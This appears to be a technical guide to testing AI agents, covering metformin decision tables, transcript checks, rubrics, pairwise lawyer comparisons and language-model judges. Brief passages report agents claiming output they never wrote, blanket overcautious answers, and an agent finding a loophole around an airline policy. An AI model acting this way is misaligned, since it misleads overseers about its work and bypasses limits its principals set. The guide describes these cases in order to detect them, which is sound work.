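| Existing | No result in the past year | Test now | Request an eGFR test | No recent result |
| Existing | Below 30 | Stop | Draft a cancellation of repeat prescriptions | 29 |
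| Existing | 30 to 44 | Review | Ask the doctor to weigh benefits and risks | 30 and 44 |
| Existing | 45 or above | Continue | Schedule a test within a year | 45 |

The thresholds come from the label, the yearly test comes from the FDA, and a clinic would supply duties such as cancelling prescriptions. The table has eight outcomes and needs ten cases. Six outcomes need one case each, and the two middle ranges need two each because they have a threshold at both ends. If the laboratory reports decimals rather than whole numbers, the case just below 30 should be 29.9.

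Writing the table exposes an ambiguity in the label, which advises against starting new patients with an eGFR "between 30 to 45" but doesn't make clear whether exactly 45 is included. The table includes it because that is the more cautious reading, but a clinician should confirm this choice. For existing patients, the label clearly sets the review to begin below 45. An eGFR of 45 therefore leads to "starting is not recommended" for a new patient and "continue" for an existing one.

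Test cases in the middle of each range would miss mistakes at the thresholds. An agent that stops the drug at 30 instead of below 30 would still give the right answer at 20, 38 and 70. The checks can contain the same mistake. Anthropic describes tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The tests asked agents to reach a certain score but passed only those that exceeded it, so models that followed the instructions got lower marks than models that ignored the target.

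Each case needs an assertion about the recommendation and another about the duty it triggers. An agent might correctly recommend stopping metformin but leave the repeat prescription active, so the patient could keep collecting the drug. The range of cases also exposes agents that always give the same cautious answer, since an agent that sends every patient for review would be right in only two of the ten cases.

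### Finding the agent's path in the transcript

An agent could guess the recommendation "continue" without opening the patient's laboratory results and often be right. The developer can therefore add an assertion that the agent retrieved the latest eGFR before making its recommendation.

An agent can mention the results file without opening it, so searching the transcript for the file's name can produce a false pass. This happened to Han and colleagues while they were building their benchmark of written procedures, when their text patterns matched filenames in the agents' narration. They now apply the patterns only to structured fields in the record of each tool call, such as the tool's name or the file's path. For work that should produce a file, they check the file itself.

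Model judges that could read the transcript made a similar mistake, giving agents credit for output that the agents had described but never written. Judges of finished files now see only the files.

An agent can open a document without following it. GPT-5.5, running in the agent software Codex, opened the right procedure in 97% of runs but scored only 0.49 out of 1 for following the required steps. Pairs of cases on either side of a threshold provide better evidence. If two patient records differ only in eGFR, 29 in one and 30 in the other, and the recommendation changes as it should in repeated trials, the agent is almost certainly using the number.

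Before using a check, Han and colleagues also try it on one run that should pass and one that should fail. This finds checks that never respond to the behaviour they are meant to detect. One of their search patterns took so long on a long transcript that the scoring program hung, so each pattern now has a time limit.

### Reaching a branch that rarely occurs

For most of the metformin cases, a developer only needs to put the right number in a test record, but some branches depend on what has already happened in the run. Suppose the agent has drafted "continue" because last year's eGFR was 48, and then a new result of 28 arrives. To test whether the agent changes its recommendation, the developer may need to run many trials before the agent happens to reach that point.

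Kohl, Kruse and colleagues at BMW and Amazon Web Services (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, solve this problem with a mock, a simple program that takes the model's place and returns prewritten replies. One of their examples tests an assistant for drivers. The mock greets the driver, looks up the customer and the vehicle, and reports that everything is fine. The driver then asks for winter tyres next Monday, and the real model takes over. Code checks that the agent looked up the available appointments and booked the right one.

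The developer has to track which steps the mock performed. The test also asserts that the agent checked the vehicle's status, but the mock made that call. The assertion can reveal a fault in the software around the model, but it provides no evidence about the model's choices. The mock might also create a situation the real model would never get into. A developer should therefore run some trials with the real model from start to finish.

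These tests check tool calls rather than wording, so they work in several languages. A request for events in Munich should lead to the same search whether the user writes in English, German or Chinese. Kohl and colleagues also check the order of calls when the order matters. For example, their agent that diagnoses cloud system faults has to look at the system's design before its error logs, because different services can produce similar errors.

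Kohl and colleagues report that the method made faults easier to trace and tests quicker to run. They acknowledge that their evidence is qualitative and that they did not compare development with and without these tests. Their examples show that the method works in practice, but not how many more faults it finds.

### When the code gives the wrong verdict

A pattern can reject a correct answer because of how the agent wrote it. In CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the grading code required "96.124991…" and rejected "96.12". Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on the benchmark, then 95% after Anthropic fixed grading errors and ran the model in less restrictive agent software. Anthropic does not separate the two effects, so strict number matching may account for only a small part of the increase.

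Checks work better when they compare values instead of text. Code can convert "29 January 2027" and "29/01/2027" to the same date, and accept a number that is correct to the precision the task requires. But loosening a check can create false passes. If the code accepts 29 January anywhere in the memo, it will pass a memo that gives the right date for the wrong clause.

An agent can also apply the rule correctly to the wrong facts. Suppose a patient's record contains an eGFR of 52 from last year and one of 28 from last week. If the agent uses the older number, it will recommend continuing the drug, which would be right for an eGFR of 52. The developer should have the agent record the eGFR and its date in separate fields, and check those fields before checking the recommendation. The results will then show whether the agent misread the record or misapplied the rule. Test records should also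 include old results, so that the agent has to choose the right one.

The decision table itself may leave out an exception. Some scans use an iodinated contrast agent, a dye injected into the patient to make the images clearer. FDA guidance is to stop metformin at or before such a scan if any of these applies:

- the patient's eGFR is between 30 and 60
- the patient has a history of liver disease, alcoholism or heart failure
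- the patient will receive the contrast agent through an artery

The doctor should retest the eGFR 48 hours after the scan. An agent that ignored all this would still pass the ten cases and would tell a patient with an eGFR of 52 to keep taking the drug.

Testing every combination would take 64 cases. Existing patients who are due for such a scan fall into four eGFR ranges (below 30, 30 to 44, 45 to 60, and above 60). Each of the three medical histories may be present or absent, and the contrast agent may or may not go through an artery (4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64). But any one of the conditions is enough to stop the drug, so the developer can test them separately with six cases. One patient has an eGFR of 60, another has 61 and none of the other conditions, and four more have 61 and a different one of the other conditions each. These six cases would miss an error that occurs only when two conditions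 coincide.

The FDA allows the patient to restart metformin if kidney function is stable, but it does not define "stable" with a number. Unless the clinic adopts its own definition, a clinician has to check that step.

Sometimes the agent finds the exception, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with the airline's loophole in τ2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. It failed the test. This was a false fail if the policy deliberately allowed that route, because the test was then too narrow, but if the airline had overlooked the route, it might prefer the agent to refuse or ask a member of staff. Code can't determine what the airline intended, so the developer should read the transcripts of failed runs and ask whoever owns the policy. In medicine, a route around a safety limit should fail until a clinician has approved it.

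### Estimating false passes and false fails

A check can give the same result on every run and still be wrong every time. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) applied about 50 fixed rules to 145 written procedures for agents. The rules covered features such as required sections and description length, and 94.5% of the procedures passed. One rule looked for words about handling errors, so the instruction "handle errors appropriately" satisfied it without telling the agent what to do.

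The scores from these rules correlated only weakly (0.14) with a model judge's scores for qualities such as clarity and completeness. The judge may have been wrong too, and most of the rule-based scores were close to 79 out of 100, which may have lowered the correlation. Still, passing the rules was little indication that the judge would find a procedure clear.

To measure how often a check is wrong, a developer needs a sample of work that experts have marked without seeing the check's results. The false pass rate is the share of faulty work that the check passes, and the false fail rate is the share of sound work that it fails.

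Suppose code checks the notice deadline in 1,000 memos, passing 900 and failing 100. A lawyer can't read them all, so the developer picks a random sample from each group:

| | Memos the code passed | Memos the code failed |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 900 | 100 |
| Read by the lawyer | 100 | 50 |
| Faulty in the sample | 3 | 30 |
| Estimated faulty in the whole group | 27 | 60 |
| Estimated sound in the whole group | 873 | 40 |

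The estimates come from scaling up each sample. The lawyer found faults in 3 of the 100 passed memos, so about 27 of the 900 are probably faulty. The estimated rates are:

false pass rate = 27 / (27 + 60) = 31%

false fail rate = 40 / (40 + 873) = 4.4%

The code misses almost a third of the memos with the wrong deadline, even though only 3% of the memos it passes have that fault. Developers often investigate only the failed memos, so they never discover the faulty ones that passed.

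The estimate is also very uncertain. With 3 faulty memos in a sample of 100, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of passed memos that are faulty is about 1.0% to 8.5%. Even if the estimate of 60 faulty memos in the failed group is exact, the false pass rate could be anywhere from 13% to 56%. If the lawyer read 400 passed memos and found 12 faulty, the range would narrow to between 21% and 44%. For a critical assertion such as the notice deadline, the extra reading may be worth the lawyer's time.

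The experts' marks can be wrong too. Five people marked the same 100 rubric items in Han and colleagues' benchmark, and pairs of them agreed on 86%, with a kappa of 0.65. For the memos, two lawyers could mark part of the sample independently and resolve their disagreements before the developer calculates the rates.

The lawyer's marks will also show why the code was wrong, for example because it did not recognise a date format. After fixing the code, the developer should estimate the rates again on a fresh sample, since the code will do better on the memos that revealed its mistakes.

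## Rubrics and what their scores measure

Every check described so far produces a verdict on one assertion. A developer with a dozen verdicts on each of several hundred memos usually also wants a single number, and can calculate one using a rubric's weights. The number's meaning depends on which criteria the rubric lists and how the developer combines them.

### From verdicts to a score

Most rubrics for professional work use criteria that are either met or not met. A positive criterion describes something a good memo contains, and adds points. A negative criterion describes a fault, and subtracts points if the memo has it. The usual score for one task is:

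score = (points for positive criteria met − points for faults found) / total points for all positive criteria

Suppose two agents write memos about the Harrow sale. Memo A is detailed, but it says the client can give notice up to 30 days after the sale. Memo B is thin, but its date is right. An invented rubric scores them like this:

| Criterion | Points | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The table lists clause 9.3 (termination) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
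| The table lists clause 12.1 (notice) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| The table gives 29 January 2027 as the last day for notice | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The memo applies the 30% threshold from Amendment 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The memo says the customer could terminate immediately if Harrow is a Competitor | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| The memo says the customer has 90 days from receiving notice to terminate | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| The table lists Schedule 4, paragraph 6 (refund) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
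| The memo says Amendment 2 replaced a threshold of 50% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| The table lists clause 15.2 (transfer), which the sale does not trigger | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| Total out of 60 | | 46 | 44 |
| Score | | 77% | 73% |

A client who relied on Memo A would breach the agreement, while one who relied on Memo B would give notice in time but might be surprised by the refund. Memo A still scores higher, because it loses 10 points for its fatal error and Memo B loses 16 for its three omissions.

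The developer could add a negative criterion worth −10 for any memo that says notice can follow the sale. Memo A would then drop to 60%, below Memo B. But this works only for errors the developer foresaw, and the penalty has less effect as the rubric grows. If the developer added 20 more points for details that only Memo A includes, Memo A would lead again, by 70% to 55%.

### A weighted mean, an all-criteria rule or a veto

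The score in the table is a weighted mean. A developer could instead require a memo to meet every criterion, or use a veto, which gives zero to any memo that fails a critical criterion and a weighted mean to the rest. The three rules rank the same two memos in three different ways:

| Rule | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 77% | 73% |
| All criteria | Fail | Fail |
| Veto on critical criteria | 0% | 73% |

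Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, uses the all-criteria rule in its Legal Agent Benchmark, an open set of 1,250 tasks with more than 75,000 criteria. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a task much like the Harrow memo. The agent receives the documents for the fictional $458 million purchase of a software company, including eight material contracts, and must report on their change-of-control provisions. The rubric has 57 criteria about nine legal issues, and the agent passes only if it meets all 57. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report that finds eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because the two it misses could change the economics of the deal.

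*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported the first scores in May, when the best model passed 7.1% of tasks. By 19 November, the leader on Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), an updated version run by an independent tester, was Gemini 4 Argon, which passed 27.1% of tasks and met 96.3% of the individual criteria. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 16.3% of tasks and met 94.6% of the criteria. The two models therefore differed by almost eleven points on tasks but by less than two points on criteria.

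This is partly because the benchmark has about 60 criteria per task. If an agent met each one with a probability of 96.3%, independently of the others, it would meet all 60 in only 10% of tasks (0.963 to the power of 60). Gemini 4 Argon met all the criteria in more than 10% of tasks, so its failures must be concentrated in some tasks.

The same arithmetic applies to the checker's mistakes. If a checker wrongly fails just 1% of the criteria that a memo meets, a flawless memo with 60 criteria will fail about 45% of the time. Faulty criteria also distort scores more under this rule. Harvey has removed 17 criteria that no agent could meet from the 120 tasks that Vals AI uses. Each had made its task impossible to pass, but would have lowered a weighted mean by only a point or two.

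The all-criteria rule also gives little information about weaker agents. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports results from a separate version of the benchmark, on which 13 of the 28 models passed no tasks. These models tied on pass rate but could still be distinguished by the share of criteria they met.

A veto avoids some of these problems by making only the most important criteria decisive. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026), a benchmark of 927 questions about company filings, calls such criteria "dealbreakers". An answer that fails one scores zero, and any other answer gets a weighted mean. In June the best model scored 57.9% on this measure, but every model answered fewer than 46% of the questions perfectly.

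An answer's score depends heavily on which criteria carry a veto. One question asked whether the health insurer Centene had to pay policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025, and the answer key said no for both years. A model replied that Centene owed rebates under particular plans in both years but none as a whole company. It missed both checks on the main conclusion and still scored 60, so neither check can have carried a veto. A veto on either would have reduced the score to zero, even though the key may be too simple. The model cited an $87.5 million rebate that a Centene subsidiary paid to policyholders in Missouri.

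A developer should therefore use few vetoes, and only where the right answer is settled. In the Harrow memo, the notice date and the 30% threshold are suitable vetoes. Whether Harrow is a Competitor is just as important, but it should not be a veto because the answer is open to dispute.

If an answer fails one criterion, capping its score on another is a milder penalty than a veto, which sets that score to zero. *LegalScope* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning, went through three versions of its rubric. The original checklist gave too many answers top marks, and a stricter version deducted too much for ordinary omissions. The final version caps the score for the validity of an answer's argument at 2 if the answer scores zero for identifying the legal constraints.

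A weighted mean is still useful for tracking an agent across many tasks, where small improvements on many criteria matter, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to send a particular memo to a client.

### How experts write and test criteria

Three large benchmarks show what it takes to write rubrics for professional work:

| | HealthBench | PRBench | ProfBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Medicine | Finance and law | Finance, consulting, physics and chemistry |
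| Experts | 262 doctors | 182 professionals | 38 professionals |
| Tasks | 5,000 conversations | 1,100 | 80 |
| Size | About 48,000 criteria | 19,356 criteria | 7,347 verdicts on pairs of a response and a criterion |

OpenAI published HealthBench in May 2025. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it involved doctors from 60 countries and uses conversations that cover 26 specialties. Its criteria fall into five categories: accuracy, completeness, communication, understanding of context and following instructions.

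For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited lawyers with a law degree and finance professionals with a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years of experience. Each expert wrote a question based on real work and then 10 to 30 criteria for the answer. Each criterion had to be correct, cover one point and include everything a grader needs. The criteria could not overlap, and together they had to describe a perfect answer.

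The experts first put each criterion into one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then chose a weight within that level's range. A critically important criterion is worth 8 to 10 points, and an optional detail is worth 1 to 3. This makes weights more consistent between experts, but because the scale stops at 10, no criterion can outweigh ten one-point details combined.

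A second expert reviewed and edited each rubric, and software checked it against the rules for writing criteria. Finally, an independent expert reviewed every criterion and judged 93.9% of them valid. This is good evidence that the criteria are sensible, but weaker evidence that people can apply them consistently. When two experts graded answers to 101 of the tasks, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.589.

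Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ProfBench*, got much better agreement. They asked experts to write 15 to 60 criteria per task and justify each one, and they banned the use of language models. An expert spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, including grading answers from three models. When two more experts regraded 1,127 of the verdicts, the kappa among all three experts was 0.912.

The difference may come from the wording of the criteria. One of ProfBench's sample criteria is whether a report states that breaching a liquidity policy could hurt a fund's credit rating. Two readers are likely to agree on whether it does. But good wording took work even for experts. Reviewers marked 41.4% of ProfBench's criteria as needing improvement at some stage.

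Experts can save some of this work by agreeing on general standards first. For *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, experts set standards for eight recurring matters, such as how to answer under uncertainty and how to adapt advice to another jurisdiction, and then wrote each rubric from these standards and the facts of the case. A law firm could likewise set general standards for memos about changes of control, and write new criteria only for the clauses of each contract.

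A total score can be hard to interpret even when the criteria are good. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that a version of GPT-5.4 set up for clinicians scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional, a harder successor to HealthBench. Answers written by doctors scored 43.7, even though the doctors had unlimited time and could search the web. The doctors' answers may have been worse, but the gap may also partly measure thoroughness, because doctors writing for colleagues may leave out points that a rubric rewards.

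OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* lists accuracy, safety, communication and appropriate escalation among the qualities its health rubrics assess. An accurate agent that communicates poorly can therefore get the same total score as an unsafe agent that communicates well. Akyürek and colleagues found that models with similar totals could have very different category scores, so developers should report those scores as well as the total.

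### Lawyers who scored and lawyers who compared

An alternative to scoring a memo is to ask a lawyer which of two memos is better. *JudgmentBench* (2026), by researchers at Stanford University, Harvey and the data company Snorkel AI, tested both methods on the same material.

The researchers took 30 tasks from an earlier Harvey benchmark, 16 about transactions and 14 about litigation. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write memos and other documents at three levels of quality: "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The prompts differed only in a profile that set analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance all to the same level. The researchers generated 50 versions of each document at each level so that no result would depend on a single unusually good or bad draft.

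Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience took part. For each task, a lawyer received three documents, one from each level, without being told which was which, and either scored them against the rubric or compared them in pairs. The lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences, so about 17 lawyers used each method on each task.

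To turn preferences into a ranking, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each level a strength. The probability that level 1 beats level 2 is:

P(1 beats 2) = e^(strength 1) / (e^(strength 1) + e^(strength 2))

The model assigns the strengths that best fit the observed results. For example, if 12 of 17 lawyers prefer the excellent memo to the good one and there are no other comparisons, the excellent memo's strength is higher by the natural logarithm of 12/5, or about 0.88. When strengths are equal, each side wins half the time. For rubrics, the researchers averaged the scores at each level.

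They then used a rank correlation to measure how well each method's ranking matched the intended order. A correlation of −1 means the order is exactly reversed.

| | Rubric scores | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Correlation on litigation tasks | 0.429 | 0.964 |
| Correlation on transactional tasks | −0.094 | 0.858 |
| Tasks where "excellent" ranked above "intermediate" | 57% | 97% |
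| Median time per score or comparison | 4.74 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The difference between the two correlations is 0.758 (95% confidence interval 0.494 to 1.021), which is unlikely to be due to chance. The excellent documents had higher rubric scores than the intermediate ones in only 57% of tasks, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The researchers also had GPT-5.4 do the lawyers' job. Its comparisons had a correlation of 0.421 with the intended order, but its rubric scores had a correlation of −0.250, so the scores tended to reverse that order. The rubrics subtract points for irrelevant material, and the more ambitious documents may have contained more of it, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

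### Does this mean that rubrics fail?

The result shows that these rubrics could not detect the differences the researchers had created, but rubrics might still be able to detect the differences that matter most to a client.

The researchers varied quality by asking the model for more depth, judgment and nuance, but a task's rubric may not include criteria for any of these. One of the 30 tasks is to identify the provisions of a services agreement that a change of control would trigger, as in the Harrow memo. Its rubric has three criteria. If the excellent and intermediate versions both met all three, they would get the same score, even if the excellent version's analysis was much better.

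The researchers considered a version of this objection. They reasoned that if the rubrics were too easy, most documents would have scored near the top, but the lawyers' scores covered the whole range. This rules out a general ceiling, but a spread can also come from differences between tasks or between lawyers. When several lawyers happened to score the same document, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.442.

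But missing criteria can't be the whole explanation, because the six qualities also included precision and completeness, which a rubric for legal work ought to reward. Either the rubrics missed relevant points that the excellent versions included, or asking for a more complete memo changed its style more than its content. The paper acknowledges that the prompts may have left stylistic clues that a lawyer could notice without assessing the substance.

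The intended order is also an imperfect standard. GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent version to the good one 69% of the time, and the good one to the intermediate one 67% of the time. A ranking can recover such small differences by pooling many opinions. If each lawyer picked the better document 69% of the time, a majority of 17 lawyers would be right about 95% of the time. The correlation of 0.908 is for the pooled preferences of many lawyers, and a single lawyer's preference would be much less reliable. The rubric averages came from just as many lawyers, so pooling doesn't explain why comparisons did better than rubrics.

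The most senior lawyers' comparisons agreed less with the intended order of the documents. The correlation was 0.737 among the 14 lawyers with four to seven years' experience and 0.224 among the seven with 20 years or more, although the two groups completed a fairly similar number of tasks. Seven lawyers are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result leaves open whether the "excellent" documents were better in ways that an experienced partner would value.

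Most importantly, the study did not plant any factual errors, so it doesn't show whether rubrics or comparisons would catch a wrong notice date. A criterion naming 29 January is designed to catch one. The median comparison took less than two minutes, which is enough to notice which of two memos is better reasoned but hardly enough to check each date against a contract, so a lawyer in a hurry might well prefer Memo A.

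The paper suggests using comparisons by default to judge overall quality, and rubrics when a developer needs to know why one piece of work is better than another. A preference for last month's agent shows the developer that something got worse, while a failed criterion about a refund shows what to fix. The paper also notes that people can audit a rubric line by line, which they can't do with a pooled preference.

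Alexander (2026), in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, gives an example of what simple criteria miss. Two memos may mention the right legal standard, but only one explains its elements, applies them to the facts and deals with competing interpretations. A criterion that only checks for a mention of the standard will pass both. Alexander works for Thomson Reuters and was promoting its legal AI product, but the example is sound. It is partly an argument for better criteria, since a rubric could also check whether the memo applies each element to the facts. It is harder to write a criterion for how persuasively the memo does so, and comparing the memos directly works better for that.

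### Removing criteria that don't work

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, tried to improve rubrics, including the ones in JudgmentBench, by removing criteria that model judges apply inconsistently. At least three judges mark the same pieces of work, and each criterion gets a score:

measurability = (pieces of work on which all judges agree + 1) / (pieces of work judged + 2)

The strictest version keeps a criterion only if it scores at least 0.8. If the judges agree on 9 of 10 memos, the criterion scores 0.83 and is kept, but if they agree on only 8, it scores 0.75 and is dropped. The formula adds 1 to the number of agreements and 2 to the number of memos so that a criterion can't get a perfect score after only one or two memos.

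On JudgmentBench, the filter raised the kappa between the judges' majority verdict and the human verdicts from 0.604 to 0.743. It chooses criteria without human verdicts, so it is cheap to run. But the rubrics still did poorly at ranking documents written for the same task. The filter can make the remaining verdicts more trustworthy, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can't add criteria for qualities the rubric omitted.

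The filter may also remove criteria that a client needs, because judges disagree about hard questions, such as whether Harrow is a Competitor, as well as badly worded ones. On one set of financial tasks, it kept only 286 of 624 criteria. A developer should rewrite a critical criterion that fails the filter, or send it to a lawyer, before considering deletion. The filter also leaves in some errors that the judges share. The judges marked 56% to 63% of JudgmentBench's criteria as met, while the humans marked 47%.

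*Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of chats in Brazilian Portuguese, drops any criterion that all 16 models pass or all 16 fail, because such criteria don't help to rank the models. It also drops criteria that the two best models fail and the worst one passes, and criteria on which a judge changes its verdict when it repeats the check.

These filters are better suited to ranking agents than to testing whether an agent is ready for use. If every current agent lists the notice clause, that criterion can't help rank them, but it would catch a new version that stopped listing the clause. A criterion that every agent fails may be impossible, like the 17 that Harvey removed, or it may reveal a weakness that all the agents share. A lawyer can usually tell which by reading the criterion. Dropping criteria that the best models fail is riskier still, because it relies on the total score to identify the best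 models, and the JudgmentBench results give reason to doubt that the score does so correctly.

### Turning a comparison into an assertion

To turn preferences between memos into an assertion about an agent, the developer must set a baseline and a limit. The assertion is then that the new version of the agent loses to the approved version in no more than a set share of comparisons.

Suppose a law firm has approved one version of its agent and wants to replace it with a new one. Both versions write memos for the same tasks, and lawyers choose the better memo in each pair without knowing which version wrote it. If the new version were equally good, it would lose about half the time. The firm decides not to accept a version that loses 60% of the time or more.

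The limit on observed losses has to be lower than 60%, because a worse version could get lucky in a small sample. This table gives the highest number of losses that keeps the chance of approving a version with a true loss rate of 60% below 5%:

| Comparisons | Most losses allowed | Chance that an equally good version passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51 | About 62% |
| 200 | 108 | About 89% |

With 100 comparisons, the firm would reject an equally good version more than a third of the time. With 200, the assertion could read: "In 200 blind comparisons, lawyers prefer the approved version's memo no more than 108 times." At JudgmentBench's median time per comparison, 200 comparisons would take lawyers a little over six hours, though long memos and careful checking would take longer.

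The calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, so 200 different tasks are better than 20 tasks with ten lawyers each, where one unusual task would affect ten results. The firm should also vary which memo comes first, because some readers and judges favour a memo for its position. It should decide how to count ties before it starts, for example as half a loss each.

A win rate is hard to interpret without the number of ties. Alexander reports that experienced lawyers judged Thomson Reuters' product stronger than an expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of 50 tasks, but the article doesn't say how many of the other tasks were ties. If most were ties, the product did about as well as the expert. If none were, it lost about 60% of the time and would fail the firm's test.

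Every new version should be compared with the original approved one, because comparing it only with the previous release can hide a gradual decline. Suppose each new version loses to the one before it 55% of the time, which is within the firm's limit. In the Bradley-Terry model, each release then lowers the agent's strength by about 0.2. After five releases, the agent is weaker by 1.0 and would lose to the original about 73% of the time.

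A new version can also win most comparisons while making a few dangerous mistakes. If it writes memos like Memo A, lawyers may prefer its fuller analysis and overlook the mistake in the notice date. The firm should therefore keep the notice date as a separate assertion and reject any version that gets it wrong, however many comparisons it wins.

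## Language models as judges of single criteria

A language model judges four of the twelve assertions about the Harrow memo. One is that the memo says the customer has 90 days from receiving notice to terminate.

### One judging call

In the simplest arrangement, each call to the model covers one criterion and one piece of work:

| Part of the call | Example |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The memo says the customer has 90 days from receiving notice to terminate |
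| Work to judge | The whole memo, including its table |
| Source extract | Clause 9.3 of the agreement |
| Instruction | Decide only whether the memo meets the criterion, and ignore its other qualities |
| Evidence to return | The sentence that settles the question, copied word for word |
| Verdict to return | Met, not met or cannot tell |

Suppose the memo says the customer may terminate within 90 days of the sale. The right verdict is "not met", because the period runs from the notice. The sentence the judge copied lets a lawyer confirm this in seconds, and code can check that it appears in the memo. If the memo never mentions the period, the judge has nothing to copy and should return "none".

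The third verdict, "cannot tell", comes from Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source program for grading with rubrics. It suits cases where the judge lacks information, for example because the memo refers to an appendix that was not included in the call. If the memo is just vague, it has not met the criterion. The developer also has to choose whether Autorubric responds to a "cannot tell" by skipping the criterion, giving partial credit or counting it as a failure. Skipping the criterion inflates the score of a memo that would have failed it, so for a critical criterion it seems safer to ask a lawyer.

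Developers differ on how much else to send the judge. Wang and colleagues left the original task out of ProfBench's judging calls because each criterion was meant to make sense without it and the extra text might confuse the judge. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) included the task in *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark for coding agents. The judge hardly needs clause 9.3 for the criterion above, because the criterion already contains the right answer. It would need the clause to decide whether "the memo describes clause 9.3 accurately". Sending the whole agreement is riskier, because it still contains the 50% threshold that Amendment 2 replaced.

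Criteria about what a text must not do need special care because a judge can reverse the verdict. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the reply asks the user no follow-up questions. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested it on a reply that consisted entirely of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained that the reply should fail but marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also marked it as met, without giving a reason. Raghavendra's team avoids this error by asking the judge only whether the text shows the described behaviour. If the behaviour is a fault, code turns a "yes" into a penalty. For the Harrow memo, the judge could answer "Does the memo advise completing the sale before giving notice?", and code would fail the memo on a "yes".

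### One criterion, all criteria or an overall mark

A developer could save money by putting every criterion into one model call. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the verdicts in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*. One of their datasets has 250 replies to instructions, with experts' yes-or-no answers on whether each reply followed each part of its instruction. They used Kendall's tau to measure agreement. It compares how two raters order the same items and runs from −1 to 1.

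| Judge | One question per call | All questions in one call |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.445 | 0.166 |

When the judges answered all the questions together, their answers leaned heavily towards "yes". The difference was much smaller on student essays, and for a few criteria GPT-4o did better when it answered all the questions in one call. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle long lists of questions better. A developer can test this by running the same 50 memos both ways.

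An overall mark is even cheaper, and it isn't necessarily less accurate. On the same replies, GPT-4o's overall marks had a tau of 0.536 with the experts' overall marks, higher than either of its results in the table. But the developer can't learn from an overall mark that the memo omitted the refund, and the judge is left to decide how much the refund matters.

### How far judges agree

These studies all used yes-or-no criteria, but they compared the judges with different things:

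| Compared with | Source | Work judged | Sample | Judge | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | Raghavendra and colleagues | Answers about software | 510 criteria, five runs | Claude Opus 4.5 | Unanimous on 99.2% |
| Other judges | Raghavendra and colleagues | Coding agents' work | 1,306 criteria | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Kappa 0.74 to 0.84 |
| Other judges | Rao and Callison-Burch | Reports by AI research systems | 2,793 pairs of verdicts | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash | 78.5%, kappa 0.53 |
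| People | Raghavendra and colleagues | Coding agents' work | 200 gradings | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kappa 0.88 |
| Experts | Wang and colleagues | Science, finance and consulting reports | Half of ProfBench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Macro F1 0.79 |
| Doctors | Han and Kim | Health chatbot replies | 654 criteria | Majority of five judges | Macro F1 0.68 |

In their paper on *Rubricon*, a system that writes rubrics automatically, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 mini eight times on criteria from ProfBench. Its verdicts agreed with each other on 97.2% of the criteria, but its kappa with ProfBench's experts was only 0.58 over more than 3,400 verdicts. The model mostly repeats its mistakes, so taking the majority of three runs would fix very few of them.

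Some judges vary more between runs. Han and Kim found that GPT-6 Luna's verdicts on HealthBench criteria differed in 8.6% of comparisons between repeated runs, while its ratings of news summaries on a five-point scale differed in 24.6%. The tasks differ, but the results are consistent with the usual advice to ask for a verdict instead of a number.

Two judges can also apply the same criterion with different strictness. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, Gemini 3 Flash gave reports from OpenAI's research system 77% of the available points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same reports 62%. The judges disagreed on 28% of the criteria about critical analysis but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing items or going into depth. Both judges still ranked the three research systems in the same order.

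SWE Atlas reports the best agreement with people, but the conditions were favourable. Experts had already removed criteria that at least two of three reviewers called invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. SWE Atlas compared three judges on 200 gradings and then picked Opus 4.5, which had the highest kappa, so that figure probably slightly overstates its agreement with people. Some of the gradings were also of Opus 4.5's own answers.

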